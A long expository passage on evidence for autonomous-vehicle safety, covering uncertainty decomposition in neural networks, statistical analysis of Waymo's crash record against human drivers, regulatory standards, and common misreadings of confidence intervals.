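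If a model can tell the two uncertainties apart, its estimate of each should stay the same when only the other changes. De Jong and colleagues argue that correlation between the estimates is the wrong test. Even perfect estimates would correlate if the ambiguous images were also the ones the network had learned least about. Checking that each estimate rises with the right kind of uncertainty isn't enough either, because an estimate of total uncertainty would pass both checks.

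They therefore changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They varied epistemic uncertainty by retraining networks on between 1% and 100% of the training data, and aleatoric uncertainty by shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels. The table gives the "leakage" for ensembles with the entropy split. Leakage is the size of the correlation between an estimate of one kind of uncertainty and the changes in accuracy caused by the other kind, and would ideally be zero.

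| Ensemble | Leakage into the epistemic estimate | Leakage into the aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 0.015 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.312 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |

The ImageNet result is the best evidence so far that an ensemble can isolate epistemic uncertainty on a large task. The ensemble's epistemic estimate closely tracked the amount of training data and barely changed when labels were shuffled. But the aleatoric estimate failed badly everywhere, and the pretrained ensemble hardly separated the two uncertainties at all. The pretrained result matters because developers often start from a pretrained network to save time and data. It may also explain part of the disagreement with Mucsányi and colleagues, whose ImageNet networks were pretrained.

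An aleatoric estimate is meant to measure irreducible chance, so it should not depend on the amount of training data or the length of training. But as the training data grew, the estimates rose in de Jong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments and fell in three of the four cases that Wimmer and colleagues tested. De Jong and colleagues trained for longer on the smaller datasets, which could account for the difference in direction.

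These experiments changed whole datasets. An ensemble could do well on average and still misjudge the particular pedestrian in front of the shuttle. De Jong and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that the separation works for individual images.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, come closer to such a test. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outputs themselves, from random functions with known noise. They could then calculate how uncertain a learner with that data should be at each input. They tested 17 methods on 312 variants of the task, ten times each. The rank correlation between the methods' estimates and the correct values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two best methods use Gaussian processes, in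 which uncertainty normally grows with distance from the training data.

If epistemic uncertainty is defined as the spread of the functions that fit the data, the correct values of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in these tasks had a correlation of 0.42. An ordinary ensemble of neural networks produced estimates of the two with a correlation of 0.36, so by this standard it did not mix them up. Earlier benchmarks seem to have counted some genuine correlation as failure. One method based on decision trees, however, produced estimates with a correlation of 1.00.

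A more worrying result for safety is that every method tracked the spread of plausible functions better than the expected error of its own predictions, which also includes systematic bias. If all the members of an ensemble are too simple in the same way, they can all give the same wrong answer. In the bottom row of the entropy table, every member gives a 1% chance that the person will step out, so both parts of the uncertainty are small even if the 1% is wrong.

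The tests covered only numerical predictions, not the recognition of objects.

### Results in favour of separation

Several recent designs distinguish the two uncertainties better by giving each its own part of the network. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part to predict avoidable errors and another to predict how much human labellers disagree. On five benchmarks, this substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates without making the predictions worse. The aleatoric estimate followed the labellers' disagreement, and the epistemic one was more sensitive to errors and to the amount of data.

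*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested such a design by removing pieces of it. Removing the part that predicts ambiguity lowered the aleatoric estimate's correlation with its target from 0.785 to 0.356 but did not affect the epistemic estimate. Making the ensemble members less varied worsened only the epistemic estimate, and five varied members did better than fifteen identical ones. The system therefore did separate the two uncertainties, but its epistemic estimate was not very accurate, with a correlation of only about 0.285 with its own target.

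*HybridFlow* (2025) reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation between the two uncertainty estimates on three numerical datasets, compared with two standard ways of training a network to predict its noise. By de Jong and colleagues' argument, a low correlation is encouraging but not enough, since two useless estimates can also be uncorrelated. Mucsányi and colleagues got a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing an ordinary network with the Mahalanobis method, which measures distance from the training data. That method was the best at spotting distorted images, but the developers had tuned it on distortions of exactly that strength, and its advantage disappeared with stronger ones.

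Training on labellers' disagreement works for photographs because ten people can label the same one. This is harder to apply to the shuttle's predictions, because each moment at the kerb happens only once, and the person either steps out or doesn't. Engineers can group similar moments, but they have to decide which moments count as similar, and the bus example shows how easily they could leave out something important.

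### Dietterich and Manheim on the open world

In reply to an online essay by David Manheim about how to prove that driverless cars are safe, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich argued that nobody can guarantee an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A car needs such an estimate so that it can drive cautiously when it is uncertain. Dietterich considers this a solved problem for situations like those in the training data, but not for new ones. Standard statistical methods can detect something new, but only if the network represents it differently from familiar things, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that it will. The car must also predict the movements of toddlers, deer, kangaroos and people riding kinds of vehicle that have not been invented yet. He concludes that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a proof would require knowing perfectly what one does not know.

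Wizgall and colleagues' experiment with wine illustrates his point about representation. They trained models on white wines and checked whether the epistemic estimates were higher for red wines than for other white wines. The best methods ranked a random red wine above a random white one about 98% of the time. But most red wines are easy to spot because their measurements are far from those of white wines. When the researchers compared only wines at equal distances from the training data, the two methods that had been best at estimating epistemic uncertainty scored 53% and 55%, hardly better than guessing. An ensemble now did best, with 67%. A classifier trained on both colours scored 95%, so the measurements did contain the difference, but the uncertainty estimates largely failed to reflect it.

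Networks sometimes give very different inputs nearly the same internal features, and later calculations then cannot tell those inputs apart. Wizgall and colleagues constrained networks to preserve distances between inputs. This raised the correlation between estimated and correct epistemic uncertainty by about 0.1 for the four methods that rely on a single network's features, but made no difference to ensembles or dropout. An improvement of 0.1 is useful, but it is far from a guarantee that a model can tell the two uncertainties apart.

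Dietterich is probably too optimistic about familiar situations. In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, nearly all the methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with human labellers' disagreement on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The highest achievable correlation is unknown, though it is less than 1 because many photographs tie. Some methods did better than others, so there seems to be room for improvement.

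Manheim agreed that safety in an open world can't be proved in general, but denied that this undermines his narrower aim of designing cars that do not *cause* accidents. He compared this to software security, where a proof that a program has no known type of vulnerability is worth having even though it doesn't stop a criminal from tricking an employee into revealing a password. He also supported research on mathematical methods that allow for possibilities outside the model. Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and renamed his essay accordingly.

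Under the narrower aim, a car that stays within its lane and stopping distance need not predict every way another driver might hit it, but it still has to perceive what is in front of it. If the shuttle fails to recognise a child on an electric unicycle and runs into the child, the shuttle has caused the accident. One of the assumptions is then that perception works, and an official would still need to know how likely that assumption is to be false.

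### From one image to a safety claim

The assessor wants to know how often the whole shuttle fails dangerously, which depends not only on the network but also on the brakes, the map and whether the test trips resembled real ones. Even a perfect estimate of the network's uncertainty about one image would therefore not establish how confident the assessor should be in the safety claim. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust the model, and that somebody has to check its predictions against outside evidence.

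An epistemic uncertainty that looks negligible from one moment to the next can also be the main uncertainty about a fleet, as it is for design B over 1,000 trips. It can also make errors correlated, as with the two braking systems, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider this the more important reason to identify it. If a network misses an object in one frame out of ten, purely by chance, the probability that it misses the object in ten frames in a row is one in ten billion. But if it misses only one kind of object, in every frame, and a tenth of all objects are of that kind, the probability is one in ten. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, so an assessor who multiplied the frame-by-frame figures could underestimate the probability by a factor of a billion.

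Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, similarly distinguishes prediction from assurance. A network may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an assessor needs to know what happens to a particular vehicle when visibility gets worse, and whether the vehicle will detect that it has left the conditions in which engineers validated it. In Zou's view, the vehicle must keep checking whether those conditions still hold as it drives.

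Such a check could connect the network's uncertainty to the safety claim. Suppose the shuttle stops safely whenever its epistemic estimate exceeds a threshold. A dangerous failure of perception then requires both a serious misjudgement and a low estimate. The engineers drive 368 trips without a serious misjudgement, which bounds its probability at one in 100 trips with 97.5% confidence. Then they stage 72 situations that make the network misjudge a scene, and the estimate exceeds the threshold every time. This bounds the chance of a missed warning at one in 20, again with 97.5% confidence. Multiplying the bounds gives

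0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

or at most one dangerous failure of perception in 2,000 trips, with 95% confidence overall. Supporting the same claim with whole trips alone would take 5,990 of them without a failure.

The saving depends on the 72 staged situations resembling the surprises the shuttle will meet in service. The wine experiment shows how wrong that assumption can be, since a method that detects one kind of novelty almost every time may hardly ever detect another. An assessor should therefore ask who chose the situations, and give more weight to those chosen without the involvement of the network's developers.

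The engineers also need to count false alarms. A shuttle that processes ten frames a second and wrongly stops on one frame in 1,000 would stop about every 100 seconds, and the operator would soon raise the threshold. The bound on missed warnings would then no longer apply, because it holds only for the threshold that the engineers tested.

Driving records could provide further evidence. Wimmer and colleagues mention a 2018 study of autonomous driving by Michelmore and colleagues, which found that epistemic uncertainty predicted accidents. An operator could check whether near misses in its own fleet follow high estimates of epistemic uncertainty. It would also have to look for near misses that followed low estimates, since in those cases the network gave no warning.

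### What would settle the dispute

The argument over definitions is about which model and which possible remedies to consider, so no experiment can settle it. Engineers can avoid most of this argument by stating what would reduce the uncertainty, such as more training data or another picture. They can test that claim whether the uncertainty is called aleatoric or epistemic.

Only testing can show whether separating the two uncertainties is useful. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that if a system is forced to decide, the source of its uncertainty may not matter. A direct test would therefore compare two versions of the shuttle. One uses a single figure for total uncertainty and slows down when it is high. The other uses separate figures for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to choose between calling an operator and waiting for a better view. After the developers have finished, an independent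 team stages scenes with unfamiliar objects, hidden objects or both, including kinds of object the developers have never considered. The team adjusts the thresholds so that both versions stop unnecessarily equally often, then counts the hazards each misses.

If one version missed 10% of the hazards and the other 5%, a test would need more than 400 scenes per version to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is manageable on a test track. If the version with two figures missed fewer hazards, including kinds its developers had not considered, engineers would have good reason to use the separate estimates in a safety case. If it did better only with familiar kinds, they could claim the benefit only for those. If it did no better, a single figure would be enough for the shuttle, and the developers could work on making that figure more accurate.

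## What driverless mileage can and cannot show

Staged scenes test one part of a vehicle at a time. The most direct evidence about a whole vehicle is how often it has hurt people on real roads. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has now driven far enough for statisticians to analyze its record.

Ten years ago, this kind of evidence looked out of reach. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to prove themselves. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, showing at 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse takes

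ln(1/0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would take 11 billion miles. If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting their cars on the market.

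Waymo deployed its cars one city at a time, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. They drove about four-fifths of those miles in 2025 and 2026.

The billions of miles in the 2016 report apply to cars that are only slightly safer than people. A much safer fleet needs far fewer, but the report's formula doesn't give an accurate number because it relies on a normal approximation. Kalra and Paddock recommend that approximation only when one expects more than 30 events, and *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises it as inaccurate for low crash counts. For a fleet that is 80% safer than people, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is fewer than a fleet with no deaths would need. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

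### Counting fatal crashes

Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a human driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars at a red light at 98 miles per hour and killed somebody in one of them. According to Miller's *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (2026), the struck car then bumped an empty Waymo waiting in the line. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that the company said was yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that another car hit the motorcyclist less than a second later and that its driver fled.

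Both crashes count, although the Waymo is not blamed in either account. Companies have to report fatal crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but it reports 55 fewer crashes with "serious injury or worse" than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%. Those two figures imply that its cars had three such crashes. Waymo's cars had therefore been in at most three fatal crashes by June 2026, not counting any on freeways, which the analysis leaves out, or any for which the company could not get the police report. The crashes in San Francisco and Tempe are probably two of the three.

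| Fatal crashes in 270 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance of so few if the true rate were 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 16% |

With two or three fatal crashes, the upper bound is more than twice the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used, but 1.09 is the wrong figure to compare it with. As Driverless Future points out, that figure counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, and one crash can kill several people. Crashes between two cars make a larger difference. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the number of *drivers* in fatal crashes per mile.

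*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that human drivers in Waymo's cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, compared with Waymo's two or three. A fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer 6% of the time, and three or fewer 16% of the time. Waymo's record is therefore encouraging but falls just short of the usual 95% standard. The human rate is also approximate, because it comes from earlier years and a different mix of cities. Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

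If the true count is two, another 16 million miles without a fatal crash would bring the upper bound below 2.2. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so this would not take long. But a company that kept checking the bound and announced success as soon as it was low enough would make the same mistake as the town that extended its test after a failure.

One could also count only the crashes that a Waymo caused. That count may well be zero, which would give the 1.1 in the top row. But one would have to compare that figure with the rate at which human drivers *cause* fatal crashes, which is lower than 2.2.

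### Why injuries give an earlier answer

The precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes, and reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to show that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do. Waymo's cars have had injury crashes, but fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company's figures imply about 183, compared with 1,024 for human drivers.

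Waymo compares the crashes it reports to NHTSA with human crashes in police records for the same counties. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with unreported crashes differently. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers started with 1,692 reports about several companies' cars, covering 977 incidents, and removed those that were not real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the description whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymos. These judgments are subjective,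 but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each one, and they counted every "maybe" against the company.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo against human drivers | 0.67 against 3.77 | 0.28 against 1.49 |
| Reduction in injury crashes (95% interval) | 82% (79–85%) | 81% (68–89%) |
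| Reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse | 95% (85–99%) | Not calculated |
| Reduction in all police-reportable crashes | Not in its main results | 68% (60–75%) |

The intervals in the Waymo column follow from its crash counts if one treats the human rate as exactly known.

For both kinds of driver, the injury-crash rates from the two methods differ by a factor of more than two, but the ratio between the drivers is almost exactly the same. This is good evidence that the reduction does not depend on one way of counting. Rates from the two methods should not be mixed, because comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the 1.49 from IIHS would give a reduction of only 55%. The studies are not completely independent, however, because both use mileage figures from Waymo.

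The two studies' results differ more for single cities. For San Francisco, Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while the IIHS figures imply 76%, based on only about five crashes. The human injury rates used for the city differ by a factor of five (6.71 and 1.27 per million miles). Unreported crashes explain only a small part of this gap. Most of it probably arises because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found slightly more crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers, though from very few crashes.

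Waymo is less careful in its public statements than in its analysis. Waymo (2026) announced that "the data is unequivocal" and that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The 841 is the best estimate of the number of injury *crashes* avoided. "At least" is right in that each such crash injures one or more people, but the true number of crashes avoided could be lower than 841.

The drop of about 80% in injuries doesn't show that deaths fell by the same amount, because the ratio of deaths to injuries among human drivers reflects human mistakes. A car that almost never hits anything at low speed could still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed, and the injury figures would barely change before the first such crash. Waymo does give some reasons to expect a large reduction in deaths. Its cars don't speed or drive drunk, and serious injuries fell by 95%. In simulated versions of real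 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its cars avoided every crash when they replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when they replaced the other driver.

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths, but this adds little evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the same 50 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

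### Koopman's doubts

The intervals in the table cover only the luck of which crashes occurred. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to other safety engineers, Phil Koopman, who has written books on the subject, lists reasons why a good record might still mislead. The first is that every software update, perhaps one a week, could invalidate the experience gained with earlier versions.

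Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool different versions, and even different manufacturers, in studies of safety technologies such as automatic braking. Splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes for each. Waymo also tests every new version before release. The pooled record is good evidence of how safe the versions have been on average, and some evidence that the company can update its software without making it much less safe. The strength of the evidence about updates depends on the number of updates as well as the number of miles. If a company has released 50 updates and none was seriously dangerous, the zero-failure rule supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that at most about 6% of its updates are seriously dangerous.

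As with design B, a small chance of a bad outcome can account for much of the risk. If there were a 2% chance that the next update made fatal crashes 50 times as frequent, the expected rate would nearly double. The company would notice some bad updates quickly. If an update tripled the rate of injury crashes, there would be about 20 of them in the next 10 million miles instead of 7. A fault that kills people without first causing many minor injuries would take much longer to detect.

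A growing fleet encounters new situations even if its software stays the same. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects new problems each time a fleet grows tenfold, because events once too rare to matter start to happen regularly. New cities also bring new weather. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its figures don't apply to snow. As with black ice in the imaginary shuttle example, another 270 million miles in the same cities would not show how safely the cars drive in snow.

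Driverless miles can also involve remote employees, whom a Waymo can ask for information when it is unsure what to do. Waymo says that the car still does the driving, and that an outside audit found the programme in line with the industry's best practices. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the employee's role should be judged by whether their decisions can hurt somebody, not by whether they have a steering wheel. Statistical claims based on these miles are about the cars and their remote staff together. If Waymo later assigned each employee twice as many cars, the old miles would be weaker evidence about the new arrangement.

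Empty trips also lower the injury figures, because fewer people can be hurt when a car is empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Six of those 31 crashes hurt somebody or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If the share had been as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Human drivers would have had about 85 over the same distance, so the reduction would have been about 66% instead of 75%. Empty trips therefore explain some of Waymo's advantage but not most of it. Waymo makes a similar argument from airbags, which go off whether or not anybody is in the car. Its crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent than for human drivers.

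### Which human drivers?

Kalra and Paddock called the human benchmark a moving target, since the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The benchmark also depends on which drivers and cars it includes. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to comparing a new robotaxi full of safety features with an average that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and 20-year-old cars.

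Waymo answers that the average is the right comparison for measuring how its cars change the safety of today's roads. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than newer cars (model years 2018 to 2021) and 92% fewer than all cars. Old cars therefore explain very little of the difference. Nobody has comparable figures for sober and attentive drivers, because mileage records don't show how far people drove while sober, even though crash records may show who was drunk.

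Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. According to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*, a Hunter College report found that Waymos across the country are in crashes with serious injuries or deaths 1.5 times as often as New York City's for-hire cars. Miller objects that one-third of the statistical case is the San Francisco crash in which the Waymo was standing at a red light. If the case rests on three crashes, as this implies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the New York rate. The comparison can't show which is safer, and any differences between New York and Phoenix traffic would weaken it further.

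Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than human drivers' does not by itself make a deployment "safe", and that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo starts driving later. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

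### The California freeway restriction

Incidents on freeways soon showed how much such limits matter. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco on 5 November 2026. Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), Waymo stressed that the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. The company also paused its freeway trips in other states.

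The restriction is consistent with the 82% reduction in injury crashes. Both Waymo's analysis and the IIHS study cover only ordinary streets, so neither shows how the cars behave at a closed freeway lane. Waymo says its freeway miles are still too few for a comparison. Adding them would not have helped much, because driving into a construction site without hitting anybody doesn't count as an injury crash.

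The three cars are also a reason to doubt the intervals, which assume that crashes are independent. Like the B shuttles, cars that run the same software share its flaws, so if workers had been standing in the closed lane, there could have been several serious crashes in one night.

The problem was not new. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes, in a link to an earlier story, that Waymo had already recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. The department said such incidents had recurred despite the company's corrections. This is a good reason to doubt that the next correction will work, and it depends on knowing how the cars failed, which a crash rate does not show.

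Koopman calls a pattern like this a risk hot spot, and gives driving into closed construction areas as an example. To show why a low average isn't enough, he imagines that autonomous cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a crossing in a school zone. Few people would accept that. Waymo's published figures show no such shift towards pedestrians, since injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%, more than injury crashes overall. But averages over whole cities could still hide a narrower hot spot, such as one involving school buses.

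### What the rules ask for

Under European, British and international rules, a manufacturer cannot establish that a driverless vehicle is safe enough with mileage alone. The European Union's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles comes closest to a numerical target. It requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though it allows other measures. It attaches no confidence level to this figure. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than this would take about 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death, which no manufacturer could drive before its first approval.

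Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it gives neither a failure rate nor a confidence level. This standard is higher than the safety of the average driver, so even a conclusive version of the Waymo comparison would not show that a vehicle meets it.

The United Nations regulation of June 2026 relies on a safety case for the absence of unreasonable risk, a standard that Koopman considers useful but insufficient. In his example, every car in a city drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads become more dangerous, but there may be no specific defect for a regulator to find. Regulators therefore need crash records, which would reveal this problem, as well as safety cases, which are better suited to finding the construction-zone problem before anybody gets hurt.

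Waymo likewise uses its record to check whether its release decisions were right. It says that the crash comparison does not establish whether its cars are safe enough, and that it decides this before each release with its safety case.

### Data that would settle the dispute

Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. American companies have to report crashes but not miles, and of the companies in the IIHS study, only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate a rate. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to make companies report mileage by month and place, and separate driverless miles from supervised ones. They also ask for one clear record per crash, the same injury scale that the police use, and a distinction between remote staff who advise a car and those who steer it.

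More detailed mileage data would answer several of Koopman's objections. With miles for each software version, outsiders could see whether the crash rate rose after an update. Separate figures for empty and occupied cars would replace the rough correction for empty trips. Mileage by time of day would help explain why 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Without it, nobody can tell whether Waymos are worse at night or drive more at night.

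To settle the question about deaths, a regulator could set a test in advance. For example, a fleet might pass if it has at most two fatal crashes, regardless of fault, in its next 290 million miles on ordinary streets. A fleet with the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would pass about 5% of the time, and one with a rate 80% lower would pass about 86% of the time. At Waymo's average pace from January 2025 to June 2026, the test would take about two years.

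Even a pass would apply only to the kinds of roads, weather and supervision in the test. The regulator would need separate mileage for freeways and snow. Until there was enough, it would need other evidence, such as tests with staged lane closures and a record of every time a car entered a closed road. Reports of incidents without injuries would be especially valuable because such incidents accumulate much faster than deaths. For example, three cars in a closed lane revealed a problem that did not show up in injury statistics from 271 million miles.

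## How readers understand confidence levels

A regulator that ran such a test would have to report the result to councillors, journalists and passengers, most of whom have never calculated a confidence level. Psychologists have studied how people interpret confidence levels and grades, mostly in experiments with students, online volunteers and intelligence analysts. Readers often misunderstand both, and experience with statistics helps little.

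Each statement in the left column could be correct, but all of them are easy to misread.

| Statement | Misreading | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "After three dangerous failures in 3,000 trips, the 95% confidence interval is 0.2 to 2.9 failures per 1,000 trips." | There is a 95% chance that the true rate is in this range. | "Our method gives a range that contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. This time the range was 0.2 to 2.9 failures per 1,000 trips." |
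| "The shuttle fails on at most one trip in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level." | There is a 95% chance that the shuttle is safe. | "A shuttle that fails more often than one trip in 1,000 had at most a 5% chance of passing this test, if the test trips were like real ones." |
| "The shuttle probably meets its target (low confidence)." | The shuttle probably misses its target. | "The shuttle is more likely than not to meet its target, but we have little evidence either way." |
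| "The chance of a dangerous failure on the next trip is one in 1,000 (90% confidence)." | The chance is 90% of one in 1,000. | "The chance is one in 1,000, which already includes our 10% doubt about whether we have understood the shuttle." |
| "The shuttle probably meets its target (low confidence)." | The shuttle meets its target. | "Nobody has tested the shuttle on ice, so one winter could change our estimate completely." |

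### Confidence intervals

*Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment. In a questionnaire, 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 psychology researchers read that a professor had reported a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. They then marked six statements about the result as true or false. By the strict definition all six are false, because the 95% describes the procedure and not this particular interval. For four of the statements, the table gives the share of each group that marked the statement true.

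| Statement | First-years | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| One can be 95% confident that it lies there | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In repeated experiments, it would lie there 95% of the time | 66% | 79% | 58% |
| The true mean is probably not zero | 73% | 68% | 86% |

The researchers accepted an average of 3.45 of the six false statements. The first-years, who had not yet taken a class on statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would accept three on average. Researchers who rated themselves as more experienced in statistics did no better than the others.

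Miller and Ulrich suggested that respondents may have been less confused than they seemed, because they may have interpreted the statements differently from the way the researchers intended. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) is a reply to them. Miller and Ulrich's explanation is most plausible for "95% confident", a phrase many textbooks use to describe confidence intervals. A questionnaire on which every right answer is "false" may also mislead people who expect a mixture. But an older study of significance tests, which Hoekstra and colleagues describe, suggests that the questionnaire's design doesn't fully explain the errors. When the questionnaire included the correct interpretation, respondents accepted it only about 11% of the time, and they still accepted about two false statements on average.

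The misreading is often harmless. Someone who initially considered every failure probability equally likely would give about a 97% chance that the true value lies in the range from the shuttle example. The misreading does more harm when there is good evidence from outside the test. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 designs, of which ten almost never fail and 90 fail on just over one trip in 1,000. Each design makes 2,995 test trips and passes if it never fails. The ten good designs pass, and so do about 5% of the other 90, which is four or five. Nearly a third of the designs that pass at the 95% confidence level therefore fail more often than the limit allows.

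Reading the 95% as the chance that a shuttle is *safe* adds another mistake, because the tests may not represent real use and the limit may be too lenient.

### Likelihood and confidence

Verbal grades such as "high confidence" avoid the technical definition of a confidence interval, but readers have trouble with them too. The grade should mainly change the width of the range that a reader has in mind. If analysts call an event "likely", for example, a reader might think of 65–75% when the analysts have high confidence and of 50–90% when the analysts have low confidence.

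In two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that confidence terms affected where people placed their estimates more than how wide they made their ranges. The 41 intelligence analysts in the first experiment also mixed up probability and confidence, which is worrying because analysts write intelligence reports as well as read them.

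A reader who distrusts a poorly supported estimate can reasonably move some way back towards what they believed before reading it. But this doesn't always mean a lower probability. For design B, distrusting the engineers' "one in a million" should make a dangerous failure seem *more* likely.

In climate reports, authors have caused some of the confusion. The IPCC once defined its confidence grades as probabilities. "Low confidence" meant about a 2 in 10 chance of being correct, according to a glossary quoted in UUA's *Well Put that in your Pipe and Smoke It*, so readers who took it to mean "unlikely" were right. The IPCC has since dropped that definition, but *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* describes confusion about how the two scales relate as a persistent problem for both authors and readers.

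Some readers may multiply the likelihood by the confidence. For a failure probability, this has the absurd effect of making the shuttle look safer when its engineers are less confident in their estimate. If they put the chance of a dangerous failure at one in 1,000 with 90% confidence, multiplying gives 0.9 in 1,000. With 50% confidence, it gives 0.5 in 1,000.

Multiplying can also make good news look too doubtful. Suppose the engineers see a 90% chance that the shuttle meets its target, and an official puts the chance that their analysis is sound at 60%. The product is 54%, but this assumes that the shuttle certainly misses its target if the analysis is unsound. If the shuttle would still have an even chance of meeting it, the answer is

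0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

Even this is right only if the engineers' 90% doesn't already allow for mistakes in their analysis.

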